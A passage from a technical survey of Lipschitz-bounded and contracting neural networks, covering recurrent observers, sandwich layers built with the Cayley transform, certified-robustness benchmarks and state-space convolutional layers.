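where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. The gates fₜ and iₜ take values between 0 and 1 and depend on both the input and the state.

De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks Are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that every CFN is ISS. This does not make two runs with the same input converge, because different states produce different gates. The team therefore removed the state from the gates and called the result a decoupled-gate network (DGN). In a single layer, the gates and the last term are then identical in both runs, and the difference obeys

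|Δhₜ₊₁| ≤ fₜ |Δhₜ|

for each unit. Inputs between −1 and 1 keep fₜ below some number less than one, so the difference vanishes exponentially. Further layers inherit the convergence, since their inputs converge. The property holds for all weights, which makes the DGN a direct parameterization that needs no matrix inequality.

The simplification limits what the network can model, because units within a layer no longer influence one another. Linearizing a DGN at a rest point under constant input gives a triangular matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1, so the network cannot reproduce a decaying oscillation near that point. Lightly damped vibrations like those of the F-16 would be hard for it to model.

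De Carli and colleagues tested it on two simpler processes. They measured fit as 100% minus the error relative to the output's variation around its mean. On a chemical reactor in which an alkaline flow controls the pH, the DGN reached 95.6%, the CFN 96.1% and an earlier LSTM trained with a stability penalty 96.5%. On a system of four water tanks, the DGN averaged 92.6% and the CFN 94.0%. An earlier gated network with a stability penalty had reached 97.0%, though on different data. The trained CFNs consistently violated the team's sufficient condition for convergence between runs, so training alone did not guarantee this convergence.

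### Observers that converge by construction

Sensors rarely measure the whole state of a plant. For a plant xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) with measurement yₜ = g(xₜ, uₜ), an observer is a dynamical system that computes an estimate x̂ of the state x from the inputs and measurements. The usual design, due to Luenberger, runs a copy of the plant model and adds a correction based on the difference between the actual and predicted measurements. If the initial estimate is correct, the observer follows the true state exactly, but for a nonlinear plant it is hard to choose a correction that makes the estimate converge from other starting points.

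Revay and colleagues reverse the two difficulties. Their observer x̂ₜ₊₁ = f_o(x̂ₜ, uₜ, yₜ) is a contracting REN, so convergence between its solutions is automatic. Training has to achieve correctness:

f_o(x, u, g(x, u)) = f(x, u) for all x and u in the operating region.

If this holds, the true state trajectory is a solution of the observer. All solutions of a contracting system approach each other, so every estimate converges to the true state.

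In practice, training leaves an error. Let ρ be the largest difference between the two sides of the correctness equation, and let the observer contract at rate α < 1 in the metric P. Then, from some time on,

|x̂ₜ − xₜ| ≤ (2ρ / (1 − α)) · √(σ_max(P) / σ_min(P)),

where σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest singular values. Each step adds an error of at most ρ and shrinks the accumulated error by the factor α, so the errors sum to at most ρ(1 + α + α² + …) = ρ/(1 − α). The square root is the overshoot β that comes with the metric P. The factor 2 leaves room for what remains of the initial error. With α = 0.95 and a singular value ratio of 4, the bound is 80ρ. Contraction thus makes the one-step error a usable training criterion, because it limits how far such errors can accumulate.

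As an example, Revay and colleagues simulated a reaction–diffusion equation from combustion modelling,

∂ξ/∂t = ∂²ξ/∂z² + ½ξ(1 − ξ)(ξ − ½),

on 51 grid points between z = 0 and z = 1. The observer knew the value at the two ends and had one sensor in the middle. It was an acyclic REN with 51 states and 200 neurons, trained on 100,000 simulated time steps. Starting from an estimate of 0 when the true state was 1 everywhere, its error quickly fell to nearly zero. A copy of the simulation started from 0 without the sensor did not converge, from which the team inferred that the plant is not contracting.

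The printed equation does not support that inference. When two solutions have the same boundary values, diffusion shrinks the difference between them at a rate of at least π², while the reaction term can enlarge it at a rate of at most 1/8. The printed equation is therefore strongly contracting, and the simulation must have differed from it. The example still shows an observer converging, but it is weaker evidence of how hard the problem was.

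The error bound also requires a constant ρ that holds for every state and input in the operating region, which cannot be proved by training because training measures only the average error at sampled points. A Lipschitz bound on the error could cover the points between samples if the samples were dense enough, but even ten values for each of 51 coordinates would make 10⁵¹ grid points. The error bound also assumes an exact plant model, no disturbances and no sensor noise.

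### Estimators without a plant model

Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, ask when an estimator can work without a model of the plant. They consider a contracting network dz/dt = κg(z, o), where o is the measurements and the gain κ sets the network's speed, followed by a decoder that turns z into a state estimate. Once the effect of its starting value has died out, z depends only on the plant's state, but the decoder can recover that state only if different plant states lead to different z.

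They prove that this holds for large enough κ under three further conditions. The measurements and their first ℓ time derivatives must determine the plant's state, z must have at least ℓ + 1 entries per measured signal, and the network must pass a rank test that almost all networks pass. With an exact decoder, the estimation error is then at most

Cκ^ℓ (e^(−κt) |initial error of z| + largest measurement error)

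for some constant C. A larger κ speeds up convergence but amplifies noise and makes the decoder harder to learn. In a simulated oscillator with ℓ = 3, the error fell until κ reached about 2 and then rose again. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

The team also trained networks to correct a mobile robot's position estimate, using 27 km of recorded driving. A contracting variant of the GRU, a common gated network, was more accurate than a standard GRU, and its results varied far less over five training runs. The standard GRU also learned to forget its initial state, so on this task it became contracting without a constraint. The constraint guaranteed contraction and made training more consistent.

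Battery management poses a similar problem, because no sensor measures the remaining charge directly. *A Novel State of Charge Estimation Algorithm for Lithium-Ion Battery* (2025) uses a REN to simplify training and reduce sensitivity to measurement noise, and reports accurate estimates in experiments at varying temperatures. *A robust machine learning-based SOC estimation approach for vanadium redox flow battery* does the same for large storage batteries and, unlike a Kalman filter, needs no battery model. Contraction ensures that the effect of a wrong initial guess fades, but the estimator's accuracy after that still depends on the data. *Data-Driven Sensor Fault Diagnosis with Proven Guarantees* (2025) trains four REN filters to diagnose faults in the four sensors of a simulated vehicle, with artificial faults added to the data.

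### Learning the constraint as well

A REN's designer must choose the matrices (Q, S, R) before training, usually without knowing which choice suits the task. Virdis, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) instead learn these matrices during training in *Learning Integral Quadratic Constraints with Applications to Observer Design*. Their plant has a known part and an unknown nonlinear part, which a REN without memory learns from data. The observer combines the known part and the learned model with a measurement correction of gain L.

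For a fixed contraction rate, a change of variables turns the condition for a contracting observer into a linear matrix inequality (LMI) in P, PL, Q, S and R. The team solves it in advance for twelve rates. Any weighted average of the solutions also satisfies the LMI at the slowest of these rates, so gradient descent can adjust the averaging weights along with the network without losing the guarantee of contraction.

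In a simulated plant with two states, the unknown part had a slope of about 0.7 in one direction and much less in the other. Pure Lipschitz certificates allowed a slope of at most 0.155 in any direction, and the observer's error settled at 0.052. General certificates, which can treat directions differently, reduced this error to 0.0019. Networks with general certificates also had a test loss about a hundred times lower than the better of two unconstrained networks.

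The advantage depended on the task. When the team reduced the slope to 0.1 or 0.05, the unconstrained networks did better. One of six fixed certificates also had a test loss within a factor of two of the learned certificate's, although losses across the six spanned more than five orders of magnitude. The learned certificate guaranteed only slow convergence, with the squared error in the metric P shrinking by 0.6% per step.

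## 2023: Sandwich layers for deep feedforward networks

The equilibrium networks of 2020 and the RENs of 2021 take their weights from a dense matrix XᵀX, but an ordinary deep network lacks most of the connections that such a matrix produces. In 2023 Wang and Manchester found a factorization that keeps the missing connections at zero, and they used it to train networks of up to 48 million parameters under the SDP-based Lipschitz bound.

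### Why an arbitrary square fails

The matrix H in the LipSDP test is block-tridiagonal. Its first and last diagonal blocks must equal γI, and the block for hidden layer k must equal 2Λₖ, which is diagonal because neurons within a layer do not feed one another. A product XᵀX generally violates all of these constraints.

Setting the unwanted entries to zero can destroy positive definiteness. For example, the matrix [1 0.9 0.9; 0.9 1 0.9; 0.9 0.9 1] is positive definite, but replacing its two off-diagonal corner entries with zero gives it a negative eigenvalue of about −0.27.

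The acyclic REN keeps the unwanted entries, which makes it computationally demanding. Each neuron receives input from all earlier ones, so a network with eight hidden layers of 100 neurons would become a chain of 800 neurons with about 320,000 connections among them instead of 70,000. A computer would have to evaluate the neurons one at a time.

### A factor that follows the layers

Wang and Manchester write H = PPᵀ, where P is a block Cholesky factor with nonzero blocks only on the diagonal and directly below it. Each block row of P overlaps only with the rows next to it, so PPᵀ is block-tridiagonal whatever the blocks contain.

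This leaves the diagonal blocks of H. If a row of P contains the blocks −V and D, the matching diagonal block of H is VVᵀ + DDᵀ, which is usually a full matrix. It becomes diagonal with the choice

V = √2 ΨB, D = √2 ΨA, AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The block is then 2Ψ(AAᵀ + BBᵀ)Ψ = 2Ψ², so the multiplier is Λ = Ψ². (The main text of the paper gives ½Ψ², but its proofs and its constants for the first and last layers require Ψ².) For two hidden layers the whole factor is

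```
      [ √γ I         0            0           0     ]
P  =  [ −√2 Ψ₀B₀     √2 Ψ₀A₀      0           0     ]
      [ 0            −√2 Ψ₁B₁     √2 Ψ₁A₁     0     ]
      [ 0            0            −√γ B₂      √γ A₂ ]
```

Multiplying out PPᵀ and comparing the blocks beside the diagonal with −Λ₀W₀, −Λ₁W₁ and −W₂ gives the weights:

W₀ = √(2γ) Ψ₀⁻¹B₀, W₁ = 2Ψ₁⁻¹B₁A₀ᵀΨ₀, W₂ = √(2γ) B₂A₁ᵀΨ₁.

In a deeper network, every weight matrix between two hidden layers has the form of W₁, with the indices moved along.

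Neighboring layers share parameters. For example, A₀ and Ψ₀ belong to the first hidden layer but also appear in W₁. A gradient step on one layer's free parameters therefore changes the weights on both sides of that layer, and this coupling lets one layer amplify a direction that the next one shrinks. The two-matrix example from the first section does this, with W₀ = diag(2, 0.5) and output matrix diag(0.5, 2). It has only one hidden layer, so its output matrix is √(2γ) B₁A₀ᵀΨ₀. Setting γ = 1, Ψ₀ = diag(0.5, 2), A₀ = B₀ = I/√2 and B₁ = I reproduces the example exactly. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 2, so a method that holds each layer's norm at 1 cannot produce them.

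### The Cayley transform

Training still requires a way to generate A and B from free parameters. The Cayley transform, which RENs already use to bound their matrix D₂₂, can do this. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) traces its basic form, the orthogonal matrix (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹ with skew-symmetric S, to Cayley in 1846.

The sandwich construction uses a version for tall matrices. For a layer with p inputs and q neurons, let X be a free q-by-q matrix and Y a free p-by-q matrix, and set

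Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists, because vᵀ(I + Z)v = |v|² + |Yv|² is positive for every nonzero v. To check that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, multiply the left side by (I + Z)ᵀ from the left and by I + Z from the right. The result is

(I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) + 4YᵀY.

Replacing I − Z with I + Z in the first term increases it by 2(Z + Zᵀ), which equals 4YᵀY. The whole expression therefore equals (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z), and undoing the two multiplications leaves the identity.

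With one input and one neuron, X cancels and Z = Y². The formulas become

A = (1 − Y²)/(1 + Y²), B = −2Y/(1 + Y²).

For Y = 0.5, this gives A = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 and B = −1/1.25 = −0.8, so A² + B² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The pair (A, B) always lies on the unit circle, and varying Y reaches every point except the one at A = −1, which would need an infinite Y. Similarly, when A is a matrix, it never has an eigenvalue of −1.

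Z is linear in X but quadratic in Y, so rescaling X would affect Z very differently from rescaling Y. Wang and Manchester therefore normalize both matrices and learn their sizes as separate numbers.

### A layer that stands alone

The shared parameters are awkward for software that assembles networks from independent modules. A change of variables removes them. Let u be the network's input and w₁, w₂ the outputs of the hidden layers, and define

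h₀ = √γ u, h₁ = √2 A₀ᵀΨ₀w₁, h₂ = √2 A₁ᵀΨ₁w₂.

Substituting the weight formulas turns each hidden layer into

h_out = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹B h_in + b),

and the output into y = √γ B₂h₂ + c. Each layer now has its own A, B, Ψ and b. The activation sits between two matrices, hence the name sandwich layer.

Every such layer is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that γ = 1 is a valid bound for it. Take two inputs that differ by Δh. Let Δv and Δw be the resulting differences before and after the activation, and write r = ΨΔw. Since ΨΔv = √2 BΔh, the slope inequality with multiplier Ψ² becomes

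|r|² ≤ √2 ΔhᵀBᵀr.

The output differs by √2 Aᵀr. Using AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

|Δh_out|² = 2|r|² − 2|Bᵀr|² ≤ 2√2 ΔhᵀBᵀr − 2|Bᵀr|² = |Δh|² − |Δh − √2 Bᵀr|²,

which is at most |Δh|². The matrix B₂ in the output layer has norm at most 1, so the full network has the bound √γ · 1 · √γ = γ.

Replacing σ with the identity function shows what A and B contribute, because the layer then reduces to the matrix 2AᵀB. In the scalar example its gain is 2 · 0.6 · (−0.8) = −0.96. The gain reaches −1 when Y is about 0.414, and no value of Y makes it lower. Wang and Manchester prove that every matrix with spectral norm at most 1 has the form 2AᵀB. Their proof splits each singular value s into the two numbers ½(√(1+s) ± √(1−s)), whose squares sum to 1 and whose doubled product is s. For s = 0.96 these are 0.8 and 0.6.

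The factors √2 B and √2 Aᵀ can each lengthen a vector by up to 41%. The condition AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I prevents both from doing so along the same direction, since a neuron with large input weights must have small output weights.

The role of Ψ depends on the activation. Wang and Manchester describe Ψσ(Ψ⁻¹v + b) as a new activation whose shape and position training can adjust for each neuron while its slope stays between 0 and 1. With tanh, for example, a larger entry of Ψ widens the range in which the neuron is nearly linear. With ReLU, however, Ψσ(Ψ⁻¹v + b) equals σ(v + Ψb), so Ψ only rescales the bias and does not let the layer represent any new functions. The 2023 experiments used ReLU by default, so any effect Ψ had there was on training.

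### Completeness, and what it leaves open

Wang and Manchester prove that the parameterization is complete, meaning that a feedforward network satisfies the LipSDP condition for a prescribed γ if and only if some choice of the free parameters produces its weights. The derivation above proves one direction. The converse starts from any weights and any Λ for which H is positive semidefinite, and sets Ψ = Λ^(1/2). The first weight matrix determines B₀, and A₀ follows from A₀A₀ᵀ = I − B₀B₀ᵀ. The second weight matrix and A₀ then determine B₁, and so on through the network, with a pseudoinverse wherever some Aₖ is singular. Each Aₖ is fixed only up to an orthogonal factor, which can be chosen to avoid the eigenvalue −1. Unlike the 2020 and 2021 parameterizations, this one has no small constant ε, so it also includes networks on the boundary of the permitted set.

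The sandwich networks include every network whose weight matrices have spectral norms that multiply to at most γ, because the SDP bound is never larger than that product.

But the parameterization is complete with respect to the SDP condition, not the true Lipschitz constant. With ReLU neurons, for example, y = σ(u) − σ(−u) is just y = u, which has Lipschitz constant 1. The smallest bound LipSDP can certify is 2, so the parameterization with γ = 1 excludes these weights. The slope of y is s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two neurons. No input activates both neurons, but LipSDP treats their slopes as independent and so has to allow for s₁ = s₂ = 1. It also ignores biases, and no bound based on the weights alone could be below 2 here, because σ(u + 1) − σ(−u + 1) has the same weights and its slope is 2 between −1 and 1.

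Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, separate these two sources of error. They define a formal Lipschitz constant, the largest gain over all combinations of neuron slopes, whether or not an input can produce them. In the example it is 2. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, they show that the SDP bound is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the formal constant. They also cite a proof that approximating the underlying matrix problem more closely is NP-hard. No fixed factor limits the gap between the formal constant and the true one.

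When some weights are excluded, other weights can sometimes still compute the same function. For example, on a bounded range, a single neuron with a large enough bias β computes the identity, y = σ(u + β) − β = u, and LipSDP certifies that network with γ = 1.

### Convolutions in the Fourier domain

Image networks use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position. The matrix for a convolution with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 image has 65,536 rows, far too many for the inverse in the Cayley transform. Trockman and Kolter (2021) had already avoided this problem for orthogonal layers in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, and Wang and Manchester adopted their method. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits the convolution into one small complex matrix per spatial frequency. Taking the conjugate transpose or inverse of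 each small matrix then transposes or inverts the whole convolution.

A convolutional sandwich layer therefore works in these steps:

1. Fourier-transform the image and the free parameters, and apply the Cayley transform at each frequency.
2. Multiply by √2 Ψ⁻¹B at each frequency and transform back to pixels.
3. Add the bias and apply the activation.
4. Transform to frequencies again, multiply by √2 AᵀΨ and return to pixels.

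Step 3 must happen in pixel space because the activation acts on each pixel separately. For an s-by-s image and q hidden channels, symmetry reduces the number of q-by-q inverses to s(⌊s/2⌋ + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down. With s = 32 and q = 64, that is 544 inverses of 64-by-64 matrices, which a graphics processor can compute in parallel.

Even so, the computation grows quickly with image size and channel count. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) estimate that preparing the parameters of a Fourier-based Cayley layer with c channels takes s²c³ operations for an s-by-s image. Layers that work directly on a k-by-k filter can need only c³k⁴. For a 3-by-3 filter and a 32-by-32 image, the leading term for the Cayley layer is about 13 times as large. The memory needed during training also grows with the image area.

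After training, the program can compute the small matrices once and store them. It can also turn a fully connected sandwich network into an ordinary network by multiplying out the weight matrices. This is impractical for convolutions. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that converting the constrained matrices back into a filter would produce one as large as the whole image, so Fourier-based layers continue to transform to and from the frequency domain after training.

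### Fitting a square wave

Wang and Manchester tested how close each design can get to its permitted Lipschitz bound γ by fitting networks to a square wave that jumps between 0 and 1. No finite γ allows a perfect fit. The best possible fit has a ramp of slope γ at each jump, so training pushes a network to be as steep as its construction permits.

They compared three other ways of building 1-Lipschitz layers. Orthogonal layers use the Cayley transform for the weight matrix alone, followed by an ordinary activation. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale the columns of a free matrix so that its spectral norm cannot exceed 1, which avoids the inverse. SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), which Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) derived in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, add a correction to their own input:

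h_out = h_in − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀh_in + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix for which T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite. Each SLL satisfies an SDP condition of its own, but there is no condition that links neighboring layers.

All the networks had eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters. A sandwich layer needs two free matrices where an ordinary layer has one, so the sandwich network had 86 neurons per layer and the others had 128. The table gives the observed bound as a percentage of the certified one.

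| Certified bound γ | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

At γ = 10, the sandwich network came close to the ideal ramp. SLL was equally tight at γ = 1 but became less tight than the sandwich network as γ grew. An SLL network reaches a larger bound by multiplying its input or output by a constant. Wang and Manchester show that this scaling excludes some residual layers that satisfy the SDP condition for that bound.

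In the fit with γ = 1, the AOL, orthogonal and sandwich layers all reached at least 99% of their individual bounds, but only the sandwich network's layers reached their limits together. The slack in the simpler designs therefore comes from how their layers combine. The spectral norms of the sandwich network's weight matrices multiplied to 65.9, so the product rule would have overstated its sensitivity by a factor of about 66. Part of that figure may come from neurons that one layer scales up and the next scales down, which raises the norms without changing the function.

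### Accuracy on photographs

The larger experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Wang and Manchester trained each design with several values of γ, kept the value that did best under a weak attack, and measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Attack sizes are Euclidean lengths, such as 36/255 (about 0.14). The sandwich, orthogonal and AOL networks shared one basic architecture, while SLL needed a different and much larger one.

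| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Attack 36/255 | Attack 108/255 | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AOL, large | 48M | 31.6% | 26.5% | 18.7% | 73 s |
| | Orthogonal, large | 48M | 52.2% | 42.5% | 27.4% | 55 s |
| | SLL, large | 118M | 54.8% | 44.0% | 27.6% | 121 s |
| | Sandwich, small | 3M | 54.2% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 19 s |
| | Sandwich, large | 48M | 57.5% | 48.5% | 32.9% | 78 s |
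| Tiny-ImageNet | Orthogonal, medium | 43M | 30.9% | 26.0% | 17.7% | 89 s |
| | SLL, medium | 314M | 30.3% | 24.6% | 15.7% | 363 s |
| | Sandwich, small | 10M | 34.7% | 29.3% | 20.5% | 60 s |
| | Sandwich, medium | 37M | 35.0% | 29.9% | 21.4% | 139 s |

On CIFAR-100, the smallest sandwich network roughly matched the largest SLL network while using a fortieth of the parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, the small sandwich network outperformed every other network in the comparison at every attack size.

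The default activation may have given the sandwich layer an advantage, however. In their own comparison of 1-Lipschitz layers, Prach and colleagues used MaxMin, which sorts its inputs in pairs, because ReLU reduces the range of functions such networks can express. Orthogonal and AOL networks might have scored higher with MaxMin. The proof for the sandwich layer does not cover MaxMin because it assumes that the activation is applied to each neuron separately.

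On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, SLL did slightly better than the sandwich layer but used 41 million parameters, compared with the sandwich layer's 3 million. The tests also included an ordinary convolutional network with no bound. With a suitable γ, all the bounded designs except AOL were more accurate than the ordinary network even on clean images, and under an attack of size 72/255 the gap approached 60 percentage points. Setting γ too small lowered accuracy on clean images, but the smallest bounds generally worked best against the larger attacks. During training, the ordinary network's test error fell, rose and fell again, while the bounded networks' test errors only fell.

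A network that withstands one attack may still fail against another, so Wang and Manchester also measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with a large enough margin to guarantee that no change up to the stated size can alter the class. For this test they trained new networks and normalized the last layer in a way that helps when there are many classes. They took the SLL results from Araujo and colleagues instead of retraining those models.

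| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SLL, small | 41M | 44.9% | 34.7% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| | SLL, extra large | 236M | 46.5% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 22.7% |
| | Sandwich | 26M | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL, small | 167M | 26.6% | 19.5% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| | SLL, extra large | 1.1B | 32.1% | 23.0% | 16.9% | 12.3% |
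| | Sandwich | 39M | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the sandwich network performed about as well as the small SLL network, but the extra-large SLL network, with nine times as many parameters as the sandwich network, beat it at every size of input change. On Tiny-ImageNet, the sandwich network beat the SLL networks at every size of change, even one 28 times as large.

These figures date from 2023, and newer designs have surpassed them. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image and uses an optimizer that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. At 36/255, its network with 256 million parameters reaches a certified accuracy of 44.1% on CIFAR-100 and 35.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. A version with two billion parameters reaches 41.2% on the much larger ImageNet dataset.

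## 2023–2026: Convolutional layers written as state-space systems

The convolutional sandwich layer treats an image as if it wrapped around at its edges. Its parameters work for only one image size, and even after training it needs either Fourier transforms or a kernel as large as the image. One alternative is to unroll the convolution into a large matrix, with a row for every channel of every output pixel, and apply the inequality for fully connected layers. The matrix then repeats the same few kernel entries throughout, and the inequality grows with the image. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) tested this approach on 14-by-14 images. A laptop with 32 GB of memory could handle only the smallest network tested, which had two layers of eight channels.

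A state-space model avoids both difficulties. It describes a convolution as a linear system with a short memory, using matrices whose size depends on the kernel but not on the image.

### A convolution as a system with memory

Take a signal that runs in one direction, such as an electrocardiogram, and a kernel of length three:

y[i] = K₀u[i] + K₁u[i−1] + K₂u[i−2] + b.

Each u[i] is a vector with one entry per channel, so K₀, K₁ and K₂ are matrices. The system has to remember the last two inputs, which form its state x[i] = (u[i−2], u[i−1]). It then takes the usual form

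x[i+1] = Ax[i] + Bu[i], y[i] = Cx[i] + Du[i] + b,

with

A = [0 I; 0 0], B = [0; I], C = [K₂ K₁], D = K₀.

A and B only move inputs through the memory, and all the learned parameters are in C, D and b. An input leaves the memory after two steps, so A² = 0.

### Chaining energy inequalities

A dissipative system cannot give out more energy than it has received or stored. For Lipschitz bounds, the "energy" is that of the difference between two runs. If a layer has input u and output w, the requirement is

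Σ ΔwᵀG_outΔw ≤ Σ ΔuᵀG_inΔu,

where the gain matrices G_in and G_out determine how much each direction counts. This is an incremental IQC with S = 0. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the designer uses the same gain matrix on both sides of each connection. The inequalities then form a chain from the network's input to its output. Setting the first gain matrix to γ²I and the last to I gives the Lipschitz bound γ.

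The two-neuron cosine network from the 2019–2020 section shows how gain matrices can tighten a Lipschitz bound. Its output is tanh(−x + 1) − tanh(−x − 1) − 0.5. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product rule gives a bound of 2. The gain matrix [1 −1; −1 1], placed between the layers, measures only the difference between the two neurons' outputs. A change Δx in the input moves each neuron's output by between 0 and −Δx, so the two movements differ by at most |Δx|. The output layer uses only this difference, so the chain certifies γ = 1. *LipKernel* (Pauli, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also fitted the cosine with both weight matrices scaled to spectral norm 1. That network peaks at only 0.76, compared with 1.02 for the original.

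For a convolution followed by an activation, w = σ(y), the layer is dissipative if some P ≻ 0 and some positive diagonal Λ satisfy

```
[ P − AᵀPA     −AᵀPB            −CᵀΛ        ]
[ −BᵀPA        G_in − BᵀPB      −DᵀΛ        ]   ⪰  0
[ −ΛC          −ΛD              2Λ − G_out  ]
```

Evaluating the quadratic form at (Δx, Δu, Δw), and writing Δx₊ for the state difference one step later, gives

ΔxᵀPΔx − Δx₊ᵀPΔx₊ + ΔuᵀG_inΔu − ΔwᵀG_outΔw ≥ 2(Δy − Δw)ᵀΛΔw ≥ 0.

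Summed over the signal, the storage terms telescope as they did for RENs. The memory starts empty, so what remains is the energy inequality.

Pauli and colleagues proved that, for fully connected networks, splitting the single large LipSDP inequality into layer-wise inequalities does not by itself change the certified bound.

### A storage matrix from the controllability Gramian

Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz-bounded 1D convolutional neural networks using the Cayley transform*, turned this inequality into a direct parameterization. They start with the four blocks in the upper left, which form a matrix F that must be positive definite. By Schur complements, F ≻ 0 is equivalent to

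T − ATAᵀ − BG_in⁻¹Bᵀ ≻ 0, where T = P⁻¹.

Setting the left side equal to HᵀH + εI, with H a free matrix, gives a linear equation for T. Its solution is

T = Σₖ Aᵏ(BG_in⁻¹Bᵀ + HᵀH + εI)(Aᵀ)ᵏ.

Control engineers call such a sum a controllability Gramian. It measures how strongly inputs can push the state in each direction. The sum normally has infinitely many terms, but with a kernel of length three only the terms for k = 0 and k = 1 are nonzero.

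The kernel follows from F. Let L_F be its Cholesky factor, so that F = L_FᵀL_F, let Ψ be a free positive diagonal matrix, and let the Cayley transform supply U and V with UᵀU + VᵀV = I. (These are the transposes of the sandwich layer's A and B.) Then

[C D] = √2 Ψ⁻¹VᵀL_F, Λ = Ψ², G_out = 2ΨUᵀUΨ.

To check the full inequality, take its Schur complement with respect to F:

2Λ − G_out − Λ[C D]F⁻¹[C D]ᵀΛ = 2Ψ(I − UᵀU − VᵀV)Ψ = 0.

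The next layer receives G_out as its G_in. A fully connected layer has no state, so F equals G_in and the formula reduces to the sandwich parameterization.

A single channel with G_in = 1 shows what H does. If H = 0 and ε is ignored, F = diag(1, 0, 0), so only K₂ can be nonzero. With HᵀH = diag(1.5, 0.5), the Gramian is T = diag(3, 1.5) and F = ⅓I, which divides the energy of each input sample equally among the three outputs it affects. Choosing Ψ = 1, U = 1/√2 and V = (1, 1, 1)/√6 then gives G_out = 1 and K₀ = K₁ = K₂ = ⅓, which is a moving average. This filter leaves a constant signal unchanged except at the ends, so no bound below 1 could hold for signals of every length.

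The team trained such networks to sort heartbeats from electrocardiograms into five classes, using 13,245 recordings for training and the same number for testing. The results are averages over five networks.

| Training | Test accuracy | Certified bound | Observed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 147 | 28.3 |
| Weaker penalty on squared weights | 92.4% | 45.7 | 13.2 |
| Stronger penalty on squared weights | 90.6% | 33.9 | 10.2 |
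| Prescribed γ = 50 | 94.7% | 45.3 | 15.1 |
| Prescribed γ = 10 | 90.0% | 9.85 | 4.06 |
| Prescribed γ = 5 | 84.8% | 4.99 | 2.20 |

With γ = 50, the network was almost as accurate as the ordinary one. The weaker penalty reached a similar certified bound but lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Training failed when the team increased the penalty further, but it still worked with small prescribed bounds. The observed bounds were less than half the certified ones, so either the certificates were loose or the search missed the most damaging inputs.

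### LipKernel: from signals to images

An image extends in two directions, and the Roesser model, introduced for image processing in 1975, gives each direction its own state:

x₁[i+1, j] = A₁₁x₁[i, j] + A₁₂x₂[i, j] + B₁u[i, j]

x₂[i, j+1] = A₂₁x₁[i, j] + A₂₂x₂[i, j] + B₂u[i, j]

y[i, j] = C₁x₁[i, j] + C₂x₂[i, j] + Du[i, j] + b.

Here x₁ carries information down to the next row, and x₂ carries it along the row. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *State space representations of the Roesser type for convolutional layers*, showed how to write down the matrices directly from the kernel. For a 3-by-3 kernel they are

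```
A₁₁ = [0 0; I 0]     A₁₂ = [K₂₂ K₂₁; K₁₂ K₁₁]     B₁ = [K₂₀; K₁₀]
A₂₁ = 0              A₂₂ = [0 I; 0 0]             B₂ = [0; I]
C₁  = [0 I]          C₂  = [K₀₂ K₀₁]              D  = K₀₀
```

The state x₂ stores the last two pixels of the current row. The state x₁ stores partial sums from the rows above that contribute to the outputs of this row and the next. With 64 input and 64 output channels, the two states together have 256 entries, regardless of image size. If the layer has equal numbers of input and output channels and K₂₂ is invertible, no Roesser model with fewer states can represent the convolution.

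The layer inequality keeps its form, with P = diag(P₁, P₂) and one block for each state. Finding a valid P is harder than before because kernel entries now appear in A₁₂ and B₁, and so also in F. The two-dimensional version of the equation for T has no solution in general. LipKernel can construct one because A₂₁ = 0 and because powers of A₁₁ and A₂₂ eventually vanish. The computation runs as follows:

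1. Treat A₁₂ and B₁, which contain two of the three kernel rows, as free parameters.
2. Compute P₂ from a Gramian sum with A₂₂, B₂ and a free matrix H₂.
3. Compute P₁ from a Gramian sum with A₁₁ and a free matrix H₁, adding a term for what x₂ and the current pixel feed into x₁. This makes F positive definite.
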